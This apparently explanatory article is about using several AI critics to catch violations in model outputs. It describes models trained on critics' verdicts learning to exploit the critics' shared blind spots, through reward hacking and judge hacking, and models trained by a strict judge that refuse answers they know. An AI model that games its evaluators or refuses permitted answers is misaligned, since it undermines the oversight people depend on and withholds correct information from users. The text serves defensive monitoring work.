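Anthropic tested whether groups of agents would listen to a member who knew something important. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted for one. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

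A critic that is the only one to spot a violation is much like an agent that is the only one to hold a decisive fact. It may never mention the violation, or the others may stick with their first impression. If the critics reported separately under the union rule, its flag would be enough.

Sharing critiques also exposes every critic to the mistakes of an unreliable one. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have identified the liar by comparing the reports, but nobody told it that any scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

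### What critics can gain from discussion

Critics can detect some violations only by combining what they know. If one critic has the delivery record and another has the assistant's reply, neither can establish that the refund promise breaks the rule until they share that information. When all the evidence fits into one critic's input, it may be better to put it there, because Anthropic's single agents did so well when given all the facts. The evidence from a large software project may not fit.

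Communication can also help critics divide up the work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual computer, and all of them could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. For comparison, the researchers ran agents that worked independently, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

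| Claude Mythos Preview | Text generated (tokens) | Flaws found | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 6.5 million | 21 | 3.2 |
| 45 agents sharing a forum | 27 million | 266 | 9.9 |

The agents that shared a forum built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. They were still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run.

But much of their advantage came from having more places to look. About half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories to which the researchers had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic judged that the two methods found about as many flaws per token. So the experiment doesn't show that discussion made the agents better at recognising a flaw in code they were already reading.

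Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The independent agents found nine flaws that the larger group had missed, despite generating about a quarter as much text. Nine is a small addition to 266, but it shows that coordination left gaps that a separate search could fill.

The risk of conformity was also lower here than in a panel that votes on one output. The agents were searching a large area, and one agent's failure to notice a flaw didn't stop another from reporting it. Several critics reading the same short reply have little work to divide, and seeing that others found nothing is more likely to discourage them.

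A developer can keep most of the benefits of both independent review and discussion by having critics submit their findings before they see anyone else's, then discuss the case to look for violations that only their combined evidence reveals. Under the union rule, discussion can't lower the detection rate if critics can only add flags. If they can also withdraw flags, the developer should require a reason that someone can check, such as a delivery date or a test result, because the other critics' failure to see a violation is weak evidence that it isn't there.

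## What changes when a model is trained to satisfy the critics?

A critic's detection rate is measured on a particular set of outputs. If a developer uses the critics' verdicts to choose which outputs to keep, or which to reward during training, the outputs change and the old rate may no longer hold. The violations that remain are mostly ones the critics miss, and a model can learn to produce more of them.

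### What selection leaves behind

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 1,000 replies, and the shop wants to train the next version on the good ones. A violation appears in 100 of them. Of these 100, 20 lie in a blind spot that all five critics share, and each critic independently catches each of the other 80 with *p* = 0.5. The shop keeps only the replies that all five critics pass. Ignoring false alarms, this is the expected result:

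| | All replies | Replies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 900 | 900 |
| Violation outside the blind spot | 80 | 2.5 |
| Violation in the blind spot | 20 | 20 |
| Share of replies with a violation | 10% | 2.4% |
| Share of violations in the blind spot | 20% | 89% |

Selection has cut the violation rate by three-quarters, but the critics are now much less useful. Together they caught 77.5% of the violations in the original replies. If they read the kept replies again, they would catch only about 11% of the remaining violations, even if the new readings were independent of the old ones.

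Choosing the output a critic rates highest from several has a similar effect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them itself. With one program per problem, the model's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on hidden tests. When the model picked from all 16, the gap was 59 points, but the pass rate of the chosen programs had risen only from 27% to 29%.

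### How training can enlarge the blind spot's share

If each new version of the assistant reproduced the mix of replies that passed, further rounds would change little. Violations outside the blind spot would disappear, and those inside it would stay at about 2.2% of replies.

That share grows if replies in the blind spot have any advantage over clean ones. False alarms can give them an advantage, as they can when one answer is checked repeatedly, because they remove only clean replies. If each critic independently flags 5% of clean replies, 22% of replies would contain a blind-spot violation after ten rounds, and 79% after twenty. The model doesn't need to intend this or know that the critics exist, because training makes whatever passed more common.

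In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) observed a less tidy version of the same process in a controlled training experiment. They trained a small model on an AI judge's scores and added a bonus whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did so sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training.

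In the other two set-ups, the model never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature. A blind spot may therefore do little harm if the model almost never produces violations of that kind, though longer training could change that.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model scores outputs during training, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2023, two teams tested whether using several reward models would make the scores harder to exploit.

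Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed for fine-tuning. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. One way they combined the five scores was to take the lowest, which is the closest equivalent of the union rule because a single low score is enough to give an answer a low combined score.

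When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using five reward models improved the final result by about 30% over using one, or by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the lowest-score rule, Coste and colleagues did not see the chosen answers get worse as selection continued. In reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the rule alone reduced the decline in quality from further training, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated it.

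All five reward models had the same pretraining, so they may have shared more errors than necessary. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuning each of them five times. They then compared ensembles of five by how often the summaries they selected beat those of the original model:

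| Reward models used to select summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five, differing only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five, differing in pretraining | 90.0% |

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining helped more, although the larger reward model that judged the wins was trained on the same preference data. The members still shared errors, and training amplified them. Lists appeared in about 50% of a chatbot's answers after training, compared with 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble gave these features high scores.

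*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why the judges' scores can't reveal such errors. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ between judges and leaves the ones they share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Even perfect agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared error, so finding one takes evidence from outside the panel. Ensembles can still be worthwhile. In a test on maths problems, five judges together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average.

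### Three judges that must all approve

Zhou tested the union rule itself, with AI judges from three model families. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval hardly changed, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the rise.

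The other two judges had played no part in this training, but they too accepted more of the model's wrong answers afterwards. The table shows one training run, and the last row multiplies the three judges' rates:

| Share of wrong answers accepted by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |
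| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |

The judges' misses were already correlated before training, and the largest change was in each judge's own miss rate. Even if the three judges had been independent throughout, the share of wrong answers that all of them accepted would have doubled. A developer who measured the correlation accurately but assumed that each *p* would stay the same would have badly underestimated that share.

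Even when the training signal was unanimous approval from the three judges, the share of wrong answers that at least one judge caught fell from 59% to 27%. The model's accuracy didn't improve.

This was a severe test because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. A model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that training can make more convincing.

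Training on AI verdicts can also work well for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used such verdicts to raise a model's accuracy on the same kind of maths problems from about 30% to over 90%. When they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

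Better judges offer some protection against models learning to fool them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models against single judges in 12 pairings. The judges accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers at the start and 47% to 99% late in training. The judges that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled least, but even the strongest ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

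### Making the critic answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to change what the judge did before giving a verdict. The judge still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In a separate training run, Zhou rewarded the model only when its answer matched one the judge had worked out without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

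The shop could have a critic work out from the policy and delivery date whether the customer is entitled to a refund before reading the reply. But the critic has to be able to solve the problem. On the programming problems, answering first made the smallest judge's selections slightly worse. Many rules, such as one against being condescending, also have no single answer for a critic to write down in advance.

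### Models learn from false alarms too

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training set, the model trained with this judge refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

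Using more judges didn't help, because they were unsure about the same answers. With a majority vote of five judges as the reward, the two models tested refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals they had known. The union rule would have rejected every answer that this majority rejected, and possibly more. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem, so a developer would have to compare refusal rates by type of question to find it.

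Wrongly accepted answers spread much less in this study. The models memorised them for particular questions, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. The judges' preferences about kinds of question and the form of an answer did spread. This suggests that isolated misses are less dangerous than a blind spot covering a recognisable kind of violation, though Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers.

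### Keeping a critic out of training

One response to these problems is to use some critics only for evaluation. If the training critics' approval keeps rising and an outside critic's doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the training critics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this comparison every 20 training steps. It looks for a growing gap, so an outside critic that is consistently stricter doesn't cause a false alarm.

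Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how well this can work. One AI verifier graded a model's answers against a list of criteria during training, while judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only evaluated. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and counted how many all three outside judges rejected:

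| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An outside critic can still miss the same errors as the training critics. When Zhou trained a model against the three-judge panel, the share of wrong answers accepted by a larger judge not used in the reward rose from 56% to 85%. That judge, Qwen3-14B, was from the same family as the trained model and one of the panel's judges, so a developer should probably choose an outside critic from a different family.

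Outside critics can also miss problems that the training criteria don't cover if they use the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger verifier, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. At least one outside critic should therefore judge the output as a whole, without the training critics' criteria.

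A critic can lose its independence even if its scores never enter the reward. If a developer tries ten training runs and keeps the one the outside critic scores highest, the developer is still using the critic's verdicts to select outputs.

### Replacing critics over time

A developer can also train new critics on the model's latest outputs, so that they learn about the violations the old ones missed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with reward models over four rounds. In each round, a larger reward model standing in for people compared new pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the results. Exploitation of the reward models tended to decrease from round to round, with most of the improvement within three rounds, but a little remained after four.

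Training each new reward model on labels from all the rounds so far worked best. A new critic trained only on the latest outputs may miss violations that earlier critics had learned to catch, and the model could return to them.

The fresh labels matter more than the change of critic. They came from the same source that defined a good answer in this experiment, so they could correct errors that the old reward models shared. Rotating through existing AI critics does not correct a blind spot that they all share.

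### Having people check what passed

People can supply that outside evidence, but only if they also review outputs that no critic flagged. In the shop example, 100 replies drawn at random from those that passed would contain about two blind-spot violations on average. A person who found them could correct the training examples or give the critics a clearer rule.

A small number of reliable checks may be enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluating model the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1% it declined slightly. Those were maths problems with known answers, though, and a person deciding whether a vague sentence amounts to a promise will be less reliable.

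Zhou cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can also teach models to mislead human evaluators. A person checking the shop's replies should therefore look up the delivery date instead of relying on how convincing the reply sounds. If the person's verdicts feed into the reward, the model can learn to exploit the person's mistakes, as it can a critic's, so the developer should keep some human checks entirely out of training.

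## How can one estimate what every critic missed?

The critics' reports don't show the violations that every critic missed. Suppose critics A and B each flag 50 of the shop's forbidden refund promises, and 25 of these are the same, so together they find 75. Their reports would look the same whether the replies contained 75 violations, 100 or 200. Closer agreement wouldn't reveal the total either. If both critics had flagged the same 50 replies, they might have found every violation, or they might have missed many of the same ones.

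Estimating how many violations every critic missed therefore requires information beyond the critics' reports. A developer can plant violations in known places, make an assumption about how the critics' misses are related, or have a person check outputs that every critic passed.

### Planting violations

One can plant known violations in some replies and run every critic on those replies. The share of the planted violations that all the critics miss is a direct estimate of the joint-miss rate, and it doesn't require assuming that the critics are independent.

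The test has to be large if joint misses are rare. When the true joint-miss rate is *r*, the chance that *s* independent planted violations include no joint miss is (1 − *r*)ˢ. To support a claim that the rate is below *r* with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so the test needs at least log(0.05) / log(1 − *r*) violations. A single joint miss raises the requirement by more than half:

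| Joint-miss rate to rule out | Planted violations needed, no joint miss | Planted violations needed, one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The result applies to real violations only if they are as hard to catch as the planted ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method of planting defects in software to Mills, who proposed it in 1972. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. In Mahmud's hardware test, models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs.

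Planted errors can be easy to catch because they contradict another passage. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed figures in the abstracts or introductions of manuscripts but left the correct figures in the results, in one case turning a 2.25-fold speed-up into a 2.5-fold one. A reviewer can catch that by comparing the two passages, but a real error may be repeated throughout the document.

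A developer can use planted violations to estimate how many real ones remain, but the estimate depends on whether both kinds are equally easy to catch. Suppose the critics catch 80 of 100 planted violations and 40 real ones. If real violations are equally easy to catch, there are 50 of them, and the critics missed 10. But if the critics catch only 60% of real violations, there are about 67, and they missed 27.

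Reusing real violations makes the test more realistic. In the documents Briand and colleagues used, the experimenters put back defects that the original developers had made, including some found only in later stages of development. The shop could do the same with refund promises that customers had complained about. This still leaves out violations that nobody has noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

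### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture–recapture doesn't need planted violations. Biologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. With critics, the violations that A found are the marked animals. If A found *n*₁ violations, B found *n*₂, and *m* are in both lists, then B found a share *m*/*n*₁ of A's violations. If B also found that share of all *N* violations, then *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, so

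*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Dong's test on scientific tables, described earlier, can be used to check the formula because the true number of faulty extracts, 140, is known. The validation program flagged 92 of them and the AI auditor 65, with 45 in common. The formula gives a total of 92 × 65 / 45 = 133, which is close to 140. The two checks together found 112, so the estimate implies that they missed 21, but they actually missed 28.

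The estimate was this close partly because of the mix of faults. Of the 28 extracts that both checks missed, 20 had shuffled values in the target column, a fault that neither check flagged. If Dong had included 200 such extracts instead of 20, and the checks had flagged none of them, the formula would still have given 133, but the true total would have been 320.

### How correlation misleads the estimate

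When critics tend to miss the same violations, they also tend to catch the same ones. The overlap *m* is then larger than it would be under independence, which makes the estimated total too small. For two critics with the same detection rate *p* and error correlation ρ, the formula gives on average about

*Np* / (*p* + ρ(1 − *p*)).

Suppose there are 100 violations, with *p* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4. Each of two critics catches 50, and both catch the same 35, so together they find 65. The formula estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 35 ≈ 71, which implies that about 6 violations remain, when the true number is 35.

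Critics with opposite strengths cause the reverse error, an overestimate. In the earlier example, one critic catches 90% of one class and 10% of the other, and its partner does the opposite. Together they find 91 of 100 violations, but both catch only 9 of the same ones, so the formula gives an estimate of 278 violations in total. Two critics that cover each other's misses well can therefore appear to have missed most of the violations.

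False alarms also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that appear when ecologists misread genetic samples. Nobody recaptures a ghost, so it adds to one list without adding to the overlap. If a fifth of B's findings are false and match nothing in A's list, the estimate is 25% too high. Before using the formula, a developer should match the two lists carefully, because two descriptions of one violation look like two violations. The developer should also confirm the findings, because false alarms could otherwise hide the effect of correlation and make a bad estimate look plausible.

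### What software inspectors found

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, using reports from software professionals at NASA who had inspected them separately. They formed every possible team of two to six inspectors from these reports and compared the estimates with the true totals. Most estimates were too low. The table shows the median error for two methods:

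| Inspectors | Method that treats all defects as equally hard to find | Jackknife, which allows some to be harder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −45% | −52% |
| 3 | −34% | −28% |

For two inspectors, the method in the first column is the *n*₁*n*₂/*m* formula. No method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for four or more. Scaling up the estimates using errors on past documents made them more variable, left some totals much too low and pushed others much too high.

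The jackknife estimates how many defects every inspector missed from the number that only one inspector found. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors, it adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times that number to the total found. It can still fail badly with AI critics. In Dong's code test, eight readings by one model flagged 33 of 110 faulty programs, 17 of them exactly once. The simple jackknife gives 33 + 17 × 7/8, or about 48 faulty programs, which implies that the readings missed 15, when they actually missed 77.

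A rough estimate may still be good enough to decide whether to inspect again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the example of a company that requires inspectors to find at least 57% of defects. The inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, but the model estimates a total of 24. The estimated detection rate is therefore 83%, while the true rate is 67%. Both exceed 57%, so the decision to stop is correct.

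El-Emam and Laitenberger then simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and defects, 1,000 times each. Chapman's variant, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, led to the best decisions overall. It also works when the lists have nothing in common, where the original formula would divide by zero. But if a method usually underestimates the total, inspections will tend to stop too early.

### An assumption that the reports cannot test

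Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every method for estimating how many cases the lists missed must assume some relationship between the cases that appear on the lists and those that appear on none. More data of the same kind won't remove the need for this assumption, because two models can fit the lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against producing an estimate if there is no good reason to accept any of the available assumptions.

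With two critics, the developer can make the assumption explicit by writing

joint misses = α × (caught only by A) × (caught only by B) / (caught by both).

The simple formula assumes that α = 1, as independence implies. In the example with ρ = 0.4, each critic catches 15 violations that the other misses, and both catch another 35. The estimate is 6 joint misses if α is 1, 13 if it is 2, and 32 if it is 5. The true α is about 5.4, but one can't calculate it from the two lists. One can estimate it by testing the critics on planted violations, provided that their misses are related in the same way on real ones.

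If the developer can't estimate α but has good reason to believe the critics' misses are positively correlated, the simple formula's result is best read as a rough minimum for what every critic missed. A high estimate is therefore a reason for concern, but a low one is only weak evidence that few violations were missed.

### Checking outputs that no critic flagged

The remaining method is to have a person carefully check a random sample of the outputs that every critic passed. Unlike a planted test, this can uncover kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

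In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had an AI model compare the claims in another model's medical answers with clinical guidelines. One run caught 36% to 41% of the errors, depending on the set-up, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. But these rates count only errors that the checker flagged at least once in the study. To look for errors the checker never flagged, an expert reviewed 100 accepted claims blind. An estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were errors, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

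The share of unflagged items that are violations is easy to confuse with the share of violations missed. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a language model flagged posts in which AI agents revealed something about their owners. People checked 361 posts it had not flagged and found six that did. The paper calls this 1.7% a false-negative rate, but it is a share of the unflagged posts. Applied to all 34,987 unflagged posts, it implies about 580 missed disclosures. That would be half of all disclosures if the model had correctly flagged 580, but 9% if it had correctly flagged 5,800.

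*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the link between the two rates. If a share π of all outputs contains a violation, the critics flag a share *b* of all outputs, and their combined detection rate is *U*, the share of unflagged outputs with a violation is

π(1 − *U*) / (1 − *b*).

In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, five independent critics catch 194 of 200 violations and leave 7,589 replies unflagged. About one in 1,200 of those unflagged replies contains a violation, so the shop would have to check about 3,600 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one violation that every critic missed.

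A small clean sample therefore says little about the detection rate. The table assumes that the shop knows its critics catch 194 violations per 10,000 replies, and shows what it could conclude with 95% confidence if the sample contained no violation:

| Unflagged replies checked | Most violations missed per 10,000 replies | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 76 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 90% |
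| 3,000 | 8 | 96% |

If at least one critic caught each of 299 planted violations, the shop could put the detection rate above 99%. Checking an unflagged reply usually gives no information about how the critics handle violations, because nearly all unflagged replies are clean.

Checking riskier outputs more often makes the work more efficient. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples posts with higher risk scores and more views more often, then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection to remove the bias. Every post has some chance of selection, whatever its score. The shop could check replies that mention refunds ten times as often as others and give each of them a tenth of the weight. It should be wary of using its critics' suspicion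 scores to choose replies, though, because the violations they all miss may be the ones they score low.

When violations are this rare, the reviewer's own false alarms can swamp the result. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of clean content, about half of the apparent violations are false. A labeller with detection rate *p* and false-alarm rate *f* will report a share *x* = *p*θ + *f*(1 − θ) when the true share is θ. The correction is

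θ = (*x* − *f*) / (*p* − *f*).

This works only if the developer knows *f* very precisely. The shop will find so few apparent joint misses that it can have a second person check each one against the policy and delivery date.

### Measure the correlation on violations alone

Including clean outputs when measuring the correlation between critics' errors can make their misses look more or less correlated than they are. Suppose half of the outputs in a test contain a violation, and two critics each miss 50% of violations and flag 5% of clean outputs, independently in both cases. Across the whole test, their errors have a correlation of 0.25 even though their misses are independent, because both critics are more likely to err on a violation.

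The opposite error, in which a low overall correlation hides the critics' shared misses, is more dangerous. Suppose only 2% of outputs contain a violation, and the two critics always miss the same violations but raise false alarms independently. The correlation between their errors on violations is 1, so the second critic catches nothing the first one misses. Across all outputs, the correlation is only 0.16 because most of the errors are false alarms.

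### Count related items together

Ten planted refund promises with nearly the same wording aren't ten independent tests, because a critic that misses one will probably miss the others. As with the effective number of critics, a sample with *k* related items per group has an effective size of roughly its actual size divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between results within a group. If the shop's 299 violations came in groups of ten with ρ = 0.5, they would count as about 54 independent ones. Finding no joint miss would then support a joint miss rate below roughly 5%, rather than the 1% that 299 independent violations would support.

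Repeated readings of the same item cause the same problem. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight pieces of code and had several AI review systems read each piece three times. One system that made two passes found the defect in 22 of 24 readings, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. Treating the readings as independent gave a *p*-value of 0.017, low enough to count as significant. When Kwon treated each piece of code as one unit, the *p*-value rose to 0.0625. More readings of the same eight pieces wouldn't have fixed this, and Kwon estimates that the test needed 12 to 25 pieces.

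Dong's 110 faulty programs came from only 56 programming problems, so Dong calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole problems instead of single programs. This method can still understate the uncertainty for rare events. In simulations with a true rate of 3%, 95% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Joint-miss rates are often that low, so a developer should be suspicious of narrow intervals around them.

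### Check the labels on both sides

A clean output wrongly labelled as a violation can look like a violation that every critic missed. If 2% of the supposed violations in a test are really clean and every critic passes them, a true joint-miss rate of 1% will appear to be about 3%. Mahmud found that in six of 120 pairs of circuit designs, the "buggy" design worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

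Wrong labels on clean items distort the false-alarm rate. In Dong's study of scientific reports, eight of the auditor's 12 apparent false alarms were correct. Most of the eight concerned a sentence saying the program had run on the inputs in a certain file, when the inputs were in the code. Removing those eight reports from the clean set lowers the false-alarm rate from 16% to 6%.

Reading the flags corrects only some of the labeling errors. The false sentence about the inputs was in nine of the reports, but the auditor objected to it in only seven, so there were also two misses that the original labels didn't show. To find such cases, someone has to check every item labeled clean that a critic flagged, and a random sample of those that no critic flagged.
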